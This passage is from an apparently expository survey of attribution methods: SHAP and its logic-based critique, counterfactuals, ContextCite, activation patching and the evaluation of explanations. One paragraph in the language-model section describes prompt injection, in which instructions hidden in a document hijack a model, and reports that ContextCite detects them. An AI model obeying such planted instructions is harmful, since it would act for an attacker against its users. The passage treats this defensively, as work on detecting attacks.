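The median applicant has 0.5 for both features. Raising her x₁ to 1 brings the total to exactly 0.5, which is enough for approval, so SHAP gives x₁ all the credit. But our applicant's total is only 0.05 above the threshold. She would lose the loan if x₁ fell by slightly more than 0.11, or if x₂ fell by slightly more than 0.5. Both changes are possible, so the counterfactual methods use both features almost equally. Their scores count how often a feature changes and ignore how far it has to move. If we compared the distances, we would find the model 4.5 times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂.

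The researchers then tested 200 cases from each of three datasets about incomes and loans. To measure necessity, they let the counterfactual methods change only one of the features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and let the others change.

On the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, changing only one of the top three features produced counterfactuals in at most half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, though this compares 17 features with one. But even changing all of the top three together didn't always produce more than one counterfactual. On two of the datasets, holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference, so its sufficiency was close to 0. On the third, the lender's loan grade dominated the model, but its sufficiency was still below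 20%.

The methods also ranked features differently. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP stayed below 0.25, and could become negative as DiCE generated more counterfactuals. In 98% of cases, DiCE's two most important features were those LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. DiCE's reward for diversity probably explains some of this difference, because it encourages changes to less obvious features. Wachter's method, which has no such reward, agreed moderately well with LIME and SHAP.

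LIME and SHAP agreed closely when Mothilal and colleagues averaged the scores over many people, but their rankings for individuals often differed significantly. Averages can therefore hide disagreements that matter to an applicant. The researchers acknowledge that using only the median case as SHAP's baseline in these tests may have weakened it.

### The logic-based critique of SHAP

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued that SHAP misleads people even when a program computes the Shapley values exactly. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features:

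| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1,1), the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output, and changing x₂ alone can't affect it, so {x₁} is both the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive set. But if all four inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and 1/4 for x₂.

The zero is the average of two effects that cancel. With no features known, the expected output is 3/4, and learning x₁ raises it by 1/4. With x₂ already known, the expected output is 5/4, and learning x₁ lowers it by 1/4. Learning x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output by 1/2, from 3/4 to 5/4, and learning it after x₁ changes nothing, so its average effect is 1/4.

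*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem also occurs in models with yes-or-no features and outputs, so it doesn't depend on unusual numerical outputs. For any number of features from four upwards, there are models and inputs for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models whose slope is bounded.

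A milder version occurs in the loan model. Suppose an applicant has savings and a guarantor but no income. Her lack of income is the only sufficient reason for the refusal. With the population as background, her Shapley values are −11/24 for income and +1/24 each for savings and the guarantor, so two irrelevant features get credit. With the all-zero baseline, all three scores are 0, including income's.

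*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that relevance and Shapley importance are different measures, so they don't have to agree. It answers that a measure of importance shouldn't give 0 to a feature that decides the prediction while giving its largest score to one that plays no part. It adds that such results contradict earlier researchers' justification of Shapley values as measures of a feature's influence on a prediction.

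The scores correctly divide the difference between an output and the average output. The refused applicant's savings did make approval more likely than it would have been for an average person, even though they couldn't save her application. But people who read the scores as a list of what decided the outcome will sometimes be wrong, and many explanations are written in a way that encourages this reading. Létoffé and colleagues go further, saying that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. The counterexamples show that such conclusions could be wrong, but they don't show how many are.

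### Logic-based scores

The critics don't reject Shapley's formula. They keep it and replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient, and 0 otherwise.

In the two-feature example, the scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For any model, a feature now scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the scores don't depend on which numbers or names represent the outputs. For our applicant at (1,1,1), the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as her ordinary Shapley values with the all-zero baseline. They match because gaining income, savings or a guarantor never hurts an application, so a set of features that secures approval when the others are absent also secures it when any of the others are present.

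*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on explaining the answers to database queries, suggests that other measures derived from the Shapley value could address the weaknesses of SHAP.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, object that the sufficiency test treats all insufficient sets as equally useless. Holding one such set fixed might rule out most of the nearby inputs that change the output, while holding another might rule out none. Their AxFi scores give partial credit. For each contrastive set Y, they count the inputs w_Y that change the output by altering exactly those features. In the version based on Shapley values, feature j then scores

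(1/n) · Σ_Y w_Y / |Y|,

where the sum runs over the contrastive sets that contain j, and n is the number of contrastive sets. Each of our applicant's two sets has one such input, (0,1,1) for {income} and (1,0,0) for {savings, guarantor}. The scores are therefore 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

These happen to equal the weighted formal feature attributions, but the two measures often disagree. In tests on a dataset about repeat offending, Huang and colleagues found that the two measures could rank different features at the top, even though both come from the same logic. Replacing averages with proofs removes irrelevant features from the ranking but doesn't determine the order of the rest.

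Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the scores based on sufficiency, by measuring how much their top five features overlapped on 11 datasets. The highest possible overlap was about 0.97. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, but the average overlap varied widely, from 0.84 on a dataset of iris flowers and 0.70 on another small dataset to 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. The iris dataset has only four features, so its rankings are bound to overlap considerably, and the low values on larger datasets are more informative. Ignatiev and colleagues, a group that also included Marques-Silva, had earlier reported a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP.

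For complex models, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so the proof no longer covers the whole model. If no other case in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, income counts as sufficient by itself, because the sample contains no counterexample. Some of the disagreement with SHAP could therefore come from sparse samples rather than errors in SHAP.

### The cost of exact answers

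Listing all the sufficient reasons can be impractical even when each one is easy to check. Suppose a lender has 20 requirements, and applicants can meet each one in either of two ways. An applicant who meets every requirement in both ways has 20 contrastive sets, one for each requirement. But a sufficient reason includes just one way of meeting each requirement, so she has 2²⁰ sufficient reasons, which is more than a million. In other models, there can be more contrastive sets than sufficient reasons.

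Decision trees are among the easier cases. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can find all the contrastive sets for a tree with yes-or-no features in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size and the number of features. Finding all the sufficient reasons can take exponential time because a tree can have exponentially many of them. AxFi uses contrastive sets, so it can also be computed in polynomial time for decision trees.

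For other models, even deciding whether a feature is relevant can be extremely hard, because a program has to find a suitable set of features and then prove a claim about every input that matches it. Yu and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a feature's formal attribution exceeds a given level is at least as hard as deciding relevance. For classifiers written as a list of alternative rules, it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems.

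Yu's group uses duality in an algorithm that proposes a candidate contrastive set and tests it. If the candidate fails, the features outside it must contain a sufficient reason, which the algorithm extracts and records. Each result rules out some later candidates. The user can stop at any time and estimate the attributions from the reasons found so far. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a program can collect the contrastive sets and find their smallest hitting set. That last step is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern solvers can do it in practice.

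In tests by Huang and colleagues, AxFi took less than a hundredth of a second per case on decision trees. On tree ensembles that classify vehicles, it took 493 seconds on average, compared with a thousandth of a second for SHAP, even though the researchers estimated the counts w_Y from 5,000 samples instead of computing them exactly. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the scores based on sufficiency, and nuSHAP uses the same kind of random sampling as other Shapley methods.

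### Exact reductions and family resemblances

The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive sets is exact for any model, and so is the equivalence between robustness and the distance to the nearest counterfactual. The other derivations are exact only from the right starting point:

| Problem | Exact reduction | Only a resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Best subset of k features | From v(S) for every set | From the k highest scores, unless the model is additive |
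| Sufficient reasons | From v(S), if outputs are 0 or 1 and every input can occur | From Shapley values |
| Interaction index | From v(S), as a difference between two Shapley values | From each feature's single score |
| Global ranking | From local scores, if their average size is what the user wants | To shares of variance or loss of accuracy |
| Counterfactual | From the response to every possible change | From the derivatives at x, unless the model is linear |
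| Robustness | From a search of every input within ε, or a bound on the slope | From the derivatives at x |
| No use of a protected attribute | From zero response to the attribute at every input | To fairness, or from a low importance score |

Every exact reduction in the table except the global ranking needs the model's outputs for many sets of features or many changed inputs. Averaging those outputs into a list of scores loses most of that information. Someone who needs a counterfactual or a sufficient reason should therefore query the model again, or apply a solver to it, rather than try to derive one from the scores.

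## Do the same two questions apply to language models and their internal parts?

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes an answer by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. We can still ask how much a part of the prompt contributed to the answer and how the answer would change if the prompt did, but first we have to choose the features and a number to represent the output.

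### Which parts of a text count as features

Suppose a lender shows a language model a letter and asks whether to approve the loan. The letter reads, "I have a steady income. I have savings. My brother will guarantee the loan." The features could be the letter's tokens or its sentences. If the prompt contains several documents, such as pages from a search engine, each document could be a feature. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) uses sentences as a compromise, because there are too many combinations of tokens to test, and paragraphs can be too coarse to show which part mattered.

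Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, points out that removing single tokens also creates unnatural inputs. Deleting "savings", for example, leaves "I have." The model's output for such a text may reveal little about its normal behaviour, just as a lender's model can behave arbitrarily on impossible applicants. Deletion can also reverse the meaning, since "I have no debts" without "no" becomes "I have debts". Deleting a whole sentence usually leaves a readable text. Another option is to replace a token with a plausible alternative, which means choosing a different baseline.

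Sensitivity is also harder to define for text. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so the gradient has many derivatives for every token. A common method adds up their magnitudes to get one score per token, which discards the signs. Another problem is that a tiny change to an embedding rarely corresponds to another word. Replacing a word and running the model again is a more meaningful check, for example changing savings of "$5,000" to "$50".

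### Turning an answer into one number

Most methods keep the original answer fixed and measure how probable it is under each altered prompt. For an answer R with tokens r₁, …, r_T, the log-probability is

log p(R | prompt) = Σ_t log p(r_t | prompt, r₁, …, r_{t−1}).

This measures support for the exact wording. If deleting a sentence made the model write "yes" instead of "approve", the sentence would get a high score even though the advice was the same. *TokenShapley* (2025) instead scores every pair of a context token and an answer token, which gives 100,000 scores for a 1,000-token context and a 100-token answer.

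Later parts of an answer also depend on earlier parts. Suppose the model writes "She has a guarantor" and then "so the lender should approve". If we keep the first statement fixed while explaining the second, deleting the brother's guarantee from the letter may have little effect, because the first statement already contains that information. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) criticises step-by-step methods for missing this indirect influence. Its method, CAGE, builds a graph of the influences between tokens and adds up the influence along the paths from the prompt.

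### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, presented a method that attributes an answer, or one statement in it, to sentences in the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, keeping each with probability 1/2.
3. Compute the probability f that the model would give the original answer from what remains.
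4. Convert f to g = log(f/(1 − f)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically 32 to 256 times, and fit a linear model to the results.

The linear model's weights w_j are the scores. The fit minimises

Σ_k [g_k − b − Σ_j w_j·v_kj]² + λ Σ_j |w_j|,

where v_kj is 1 if trial k kept sentence j and 0 otherwise. The second sum penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly 0. This suits most answers, which depend on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with few trials. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

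Suppose the language model approves the loan with probability 0.9 if the letter mentions an income and either savings or a guarantor, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. If ContextCite tests all eight combinations of sentences once each and applies no penalty, it gives the income sentence a score of 3.30 and each of the others 1.10. Deleting one sentence at a time would again give the savings and guarantor sentences scores of 0. ContextCite measures importance much as LIME does when LIME weights all its variations equally.

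*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, July 2026) tested ContextCite and three other methods on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One test deleted random sets of sentences and compared the ranking of the actual effects with the ranking the scores predicted. ContextCite's rank correlation was between 0.77 and 0.97 across three question-answering and summarisation datasets, the highest of the four methods every time. But the test favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to this kind of deletion.

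### When the model doesn't need the passage

Trinh and colleagues also examined what happens when a prompt repeats training material. They trained each model further on cybersecurity documents, then asked it questions accompanied by six passages, three from those documents and three from documents left out of this training.

The methods ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training. The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average. ContextCite's scores also tended to fall after the training.

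The researchers regard this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite not to attribute a statement to the context if the model learned it in training. If the model can now answer without a passage, the passage contributes less to the answer, so a lower score is correct. It does not show that the passage is irrelevant or that its contents are false.

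Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages came from the training documents. No method was right more than about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Deleting a passage from the prompt doesn't delete what the model learned from it, so these methods can't directly measure what training contributed.

Passages can also replace each other. On the largest model before the extra training, the passage ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context when it was used alone. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain. The passage was often sufficient but rarely necessary.

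### Using attention to predict deletions

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra model runs for each answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced this cost with a method called AT2. Language models contain many attention heads, which are components that control how much information each token receives from the tokens before it. Averaging the attention weights over all heads is unreliable as a measure of importance, because some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 learns a coefficient θ_h for each head h and scores a source s as

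score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · A_h(s),

where A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to s while the model writes the answer.

Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 model runs, with 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 examples. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run. In tests on three models, AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every answer, and consistently better than gradient magnitudes. The tests included a reasoning model, for which AT2 attributed the final answer to parts of the reasoning text before it.

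AT2 uses a model's internal parts to estimate the importance of its inputs. Researchers also measure the importance of the internal parts themselves.

### Replacing one component's output

A language model's components, such as attention heads and neurons, each produce a value called an activation at every token position. The simplest way to measure a component's importance is ablation, which sets its activation to zero or another neutral value. But the component may never normally produce zero.

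Activation patching instead takes a replacement value from a run on another prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used it on prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:", which the model should complete with "Spain". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on this prompt, x, and record the loss L, such as the negative log-probability of "Spain".
2. Run the model on a reference prompt, x′, such as "City: Beijing, Country:", and save the activation of component n.
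3. Run the model on x again, but replace n's activation with the saved one. Record the new loss.

The effect of the component is

I(n) = L(x with n ← n(x′)) − L(x).

Patching measures importance with x′ as the baseline. Because the two prompts differ only in the city and the country, a component that handles their shared format gets a score near 0 even if the model depends on it. The replacement is a value the component has produced, but it may never occur alongside the other activations in the run, so patching reduces the problem of unnatural inputs without removing it.

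In the loan model, replacing an internal value can reveal more than removing inputs. Suppose the model computes h = savings OR guarantor, then f = income AND h. For the applicant at (1,1,1), replacing h with its value from (0,0,0) changes the output from 1 to 0, so h is necessary, although removing savings or the guarantor alone has no effect. Placing h = 1 in the run for (0,0,0) leaves the output at 0 because income is still missing. Researchers patch in both directions, and the results can differ.

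### Estimating the effect from the slope

Activation patching requires a separate model run for each component, which takes too much compute in a large model. For example, in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt involves about 2.7 billion neuron activations.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects together by assuming that the loss changes in a straight line:

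I(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n,

with the derivative taken on the run for x. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, instead of billions of runs. Like gradient times input, the formula estimates importance from sensitivity.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components with attribution patching, then checking the top ones with activation patching. Checking 1,000 neurons takes about 1,000 more runs. This check identifies components whose estimated effects are too large, but an important component with a very small estimate may rank too low to be checked.

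### When the slope misses the effect

The small loan network, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) with z = 2i + s + g − 2.5, shows how saturation causes such misses. The component here is the sum u = s + g, which falls from 2 to 0 when we patch in its value from the input (0,0,0). A steeper network, which multiplies z by 5, makes the same decision on all eight inputs.

| Network | Actual change in p | Estimate from the slope |
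|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.440 | −0.298 |
| Five times steeper | −0.924 | −0.0055 |

In the steeper network, the slope at (1,1,1) is almost flat, so the estimate is about 167 times too small. Integrated gradients avoid this error but take more runs.

Kramár and colleagues found the same problem in attention heads, which convert scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. When one token has almost all the weight, a small change in the scores barely affects the weights, but a large one could shift weight to other tokens. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the straight-line approximation only for later steps. This adds less computation than two ordinary runs, and it eliminated many of the misses in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model.

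Other misses come from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the loss by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. GradDrop is meant to fix this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the magnitudes of the resulting estimates. For two of the largest misses that it corrected, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which fits this explanation. A third had no direct effect, so the explanation fits it less well.

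The approximation's accuracy can vary greatly between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π₀.₅, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In some tests, the estimates understated the effects more in later layers. The paper's explanation is the straight-line approximation, but these figures don't show how much of the error comes from saturation.

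Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the difference in activations but changes how the gradient passes back through the network, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). *RelP* (2025) compared it with ordinary attribution patching on eight language models with up to 7 billion parameters. RelP approximated activation patching more accurately, particularly for the outputs of the feed-forward layers and the running total that each layer adds to.

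### Inputs, training data and components

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that attribution to inputs, to training examples and to components has one common form. In each case, a function assigns scores to the parts of something that helped produce an output f(x). Researchers in three separate fields have developed matching methods:

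| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or replace one part | Occlusion | Retraining without one example | Activation patching |
| Average over many sets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use derivatives | Gradient times input | GradDot | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model to random removals | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The distinction between importance and sensitivity applies to all three columns. GradDot, for example, is a measure of sensitivity. It scores a training example x⁽ʲ⁾ by

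∇L(x⁽ʲ⁾) · ∇L(x),

where both gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters. A small training step on x⁽ʲ⁾ changes the loss on x in proportion to this product. The columns also share a weakness, since removing one part at a time misses parts that can replace each other.

But removal means something different in each column. Removing an input feature leaves the model unchanged and takes one new run. Removing a training example means training a new model, which takes far more computation and can give a different result each time because training is partly random. The score therefore describes the training procedure as well as the finished model. Patching a component keeps the prompt and the parameters the same but changes the model's intermediate computation.

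Input features may be correlated in the world, but they don't depend on each other within the model. A component's activation does depend on earlier components, so patching an early one also changes later ones. If a signal passes through three components in a row, replacing any one of them can remove the whole effect, so adding up their scores would count it three times. Loan features and tokens are also ready-made units, whereas a researcher has to choose whether to divide a network into neurons, heads or layers.

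The table is good evidence that the methods share their mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also hope that the unified view will lead to new methods, such as applying second derivatives to components, as researchers already do for inputs and training data. This is still a research proposal. They acknowledge the opposing view that the three fields have benefited from developing separately, with their own aims and standards of comparison. A shared formula doesn't guarantee that a method will be equally accurate for all three kinds of part.

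### A different meaning of "feature"

In research on sparse autoencoders, a "feature" is a learned direction inside a model and not an input variable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

a ≈ b + Σ_k z_k·d_k,

where b is a constant, d_k are the directions, and most of the weights z_k are 0 for any given text. Some directions activate on recognisable subjects, such as watermelons or harmful requests. A token is part of the prompt before the model runs, whereas z_k is a value computed from the text up to that point.

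The two questions also apply to learned directions. Setting z_k to 0 measures the direction's importance, and the derivative of the output with respect to z_k measures the output's sensitivity to it. But Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use "feature sensitivity" to mean the probability that a direction activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. They had a language model write such texts and counted how often the direction activated.

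Of 1,347 directions in Gemma 2 2B that scored high for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of texts that had failed to activate a direction as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it. A direction that appears to represent harmful requests may therefore fail to activate on many of them, so it may be important for one prompt but not for a similar one.

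### What input attribution adds

Input attribution describes a model's behaviour in terms that users can act on. If an answer depends on a particular sentence in a document, a reader can check or delete that sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model will read. When the attack worked, ContextCite gave the hidden instructions the highest score more than 95% of the time. A reader who knew only that a certain attention head mattered would not have known which sentence to remove.

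ContextCite also needs only the probability of a given answer, not access to the model's internals. Researchers who do have access can use input attribution to decide which internal parts to examine. Bau Lab suggests finding the tokens that matter, then the attention heads that attend to them, and then patching those heads. Input attribution also helps researchers interpret a component by identifying which words activate it.

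Scores based only on a model's outputs can't show how it combined the inputs. The loan model could compute "income AND (savings OR guarantor)", or it could compute "income AND savings" and "income AND guarantor" separately and approve if either is true. Both versions give the same output for every applicant, so their scores are the same too. Activation patching distinguishes them when all three inputs are 1. Replacing the component for "savings OR guarantor" reverses the decision in the first version, while replacing only one of the two components in the second has no effect.

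A high score also doesn't show that a sentence supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds what caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds what supports it. If the letter says "My brother will guarantee the loan if he finds a job" and the model answers that the applicant has a guarantor, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score because it caused the answer, even though the answer is wrong.

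## How are the scores tested, and what have the tests found?

Most models have no list of correct attribution scores to check a method against, so researchers test whether the scores have some property that good scores should have. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. Some tests favor scores that measure importance, some favor scores that measure sensitivity, and some favor scores that match facts about the data that the model may not have learned, so a method that computes its scores correctly can pass one test and fail another.

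### Removing features in ranked order

A deletion test measures importance by removing an input's features one at a time, starting with the highest score, and recording the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, and the output should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

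In 2016, Wojciech Samek and colleagues summarised the deletion test in one number, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For a single input, it is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_{k=0}^{L} [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where L is the number of removals and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input without its k highest-ranked features. Researchers average this over many inputs, and a higher value is better.

For the loan applicant at (1,1,1), suppose the test removes a feature by setting it to 0. If income is removed first, the output drops to 0 at once and stays there, so the AOPC is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4. If savings are removed first, then the guarantor, then income, the AOPC is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. The ranking with income at the top correctly gets the higher result. But the AOPC depends only on the order of the scores. Her Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and her derivatives of 1, 0 and 0 both put income first, so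 they get the same result, even though the derivatives measure sensitivity and the test is meant to assess importance.

The result also depends on how the test removes features. Suppose the baseline is an applicant who has only an income. Relative to that baseline, the Shapley values are 0 for income and 1/2 each for savings and the guarantor. Removing income now changes nothing, because the baseline applicant has one too:

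| Order of removal | AOPC, all-zero baseline | AOPC, income-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, guarantor | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Savings, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each ranking wins when the test uses the baseline that produced it. A test that removes features the same way the method does is therefore partly circular. It can show that the method ranks contributions correctly relative to its own baseline, but not that the baseline is sensible.

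In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues defend using the method's own baseline. They argue that the scores have no clear meaning without it and that a different replacement value could bias the test. This is reasonable for checking one method's calculations, but it doesn't help someone choose between two methods with different baselines.

Removing features can also create unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph full of blacked-out patches, and the output may then fall only because the model can't handle them.

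### Making small changes

Other tests change the features slightly and compare the model's response with the response that the scores predict. If feature j changes by a small amount δ_j and has a score of a_j, the scores pass when

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ_j a_j·δ_j.

For a smooth function, the derivatives satisfy this best as the changes shrink, so the test rewards sensitivity.

The two kinds of test can give opposite rankings the better score. For example, adding a second feature to the earlier function that levels off gives f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁) + 0.1·x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, lowering x₁ by 0.1 changes nothing, while lowering x₂ by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.01, so ranking x₂ first scores better on a small-change test. But replacing x₁ with a baseline of zero lowers the output by 1, while doing the same to x₂ lowers it by only 0.1. The AOPC is 0.7 if x₁ is removed first and 0.4 if x₂ is,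 so ranking x₁ first scores better on a deletion test.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unrealistic inputs with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far the accuracy falls. Many popular attribution methods did no better than choosing which pixels to remove at random.

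But retraining measures what information remains in the data rather than which features the original model used. ROAR shares this weakness with DiffROAR and LOCO. If the lender's model uses only income, but savings always track income, a retrained model can use savings instead, and ROAR would count the correct ranking as a failure.

Cai and colleagues found another reason for ROAR's results. ROAR removes features with large negative scores last, so many informative features stay in the data. Part of a photograph can raise a network's score for "kite" but raise its scores for other classes more, which lowers the probability of "kite" and gives that part a negative attribution. After the positive features are removed, a new network can learn to recognise kites from the parts that remain.

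Their alternative keeps the highest-scoring features, removes the rest, and adjusts only the last layer of the original network, which keeps the test closer to the model being explained. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the usual training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative. The area between the two accuracy curves summarises a method's performance, and a random ranking should score about 0.

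On three small image datasets and one network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, integrated gradients scored between 20 and 72, SmoothGrad between 1 and 39, and plain gradients between −1 and 26. Cai and colleagues take the ranking on the small datasets as support for their test because theory had led them to expect it. That argument is also partly circular, since the test removes features using the baseline of integrated gradients, the method they expected to score highest.

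On Swin-T, an ImageNet network with a different design, integrated gradients scored 3.3, against 14.4 for SmoothGrad. A version of integrated gradients that adds noise to the points along the path scored 30. Cai and colleagues suggest that the output may be flat along much of the path, or that the features' effects may cancel. They illustrate the second idea with f = (x₁ − x₂)², where integrated gradients score both features 0 at (1,1) relative to (0,0). But the output is 0 at both points, so any complete method that treats the two features alike must score them 0. The example therefore doesn't explain why adding noise helped.

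### Data with known answers

Researchers can also create data in which they know which features matter, as Koenen and Wright did with their simulations and Higgs and colleagues did with the Lorenz-63 system. The benchmark *ChaosMining* (2024) hides useful features among useless ones in three kinds of data:

- In the numerical tasks, a formula calculates the target from a few features, and the standard version adds 100 irrelevant ones.
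- In the image tasks, a small photograph sits on a background of random noise or flowers, and the network has to classify the small photograph.
- In the sound tasks, one of ten channels carries a spoken command and the others carry noise.

A method does well if its highest scores fall on the useful part of the input. Plain gradients usually did best of the four methods tested, ahead of integrated gradients, feature ablation and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of a network's units with their activity at a baseline. But ablating patches of pixels worked better, for example, when the small photograph was always in the same place on a flower background.

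These results agree with Koenen and Wright's finding that gradients are good at detecting whether a model uses a feature at all.

Every method did better when the model was more accurate. One likely reason is that a poor model relies partly on the noise. A method that correctly reported this would score lower, because the test's correct answers are based on the data rather than the model.

### Suppressor variables

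The same conflict arises even for the best possible model if the data contain suppressor variables. These variables, like age in the earlier blood pressure example, improve a model's predictions but carry no information about the target by themselves.

Haufe and colleagues give an example with a target Y that is +1 or −1 and two features, X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are correlated noise. Suppose H₁ and H₂ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. X₂ is independent of Y, so knowing only X₂ doesn't help predict Y. But the best linear model uses X₁ − 0.8·X₂, because the subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.36.

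The model makes more mistakes when a test removes or shuffles X₂, so methods that give X₂ a high score do better on deletion tests. Haufe and colleagues object to this. They list gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give credit to suppressors such as X₂. Members of the same group have proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

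As in the blood pressure example, the credit is misleading as evidence about the target but accurate as a description of the model.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to start by stating a purpose. They discuss four common ones: checking a model, finding faults in its data, making scientific discoveries, and deciding what to change to get a different result. For each purpose, researchers would define what makes an explanation correct, design a method to meet that definition, and test it on data with known answers. Researchers usually start with the method instead. LIME's inventors, for example, never defined which features it ought to highlight, so the algorithm itself defines which features are important.

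Their proposal makes tests easier to interpret but doesn't supply the methods. Pattern and PatternAttribution, two methods that account for the structure of the data, correctly reject the suppressors in the group's linear examples. For nonlinear problems, they either can't be used or perform poorly.

### Do the scores depend on what the model learned?

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and computed the scores again. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned. But passing the check proves little, because a method that returned new random scores every time would also pass.

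In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead of the weights. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped distinguish dogs from cats. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, which made it uninformative. The third version had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

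The networks trained on confounded data did use the watermark as a clue. Their AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, was 0.92 on similarly confounded test images. It fell to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs.

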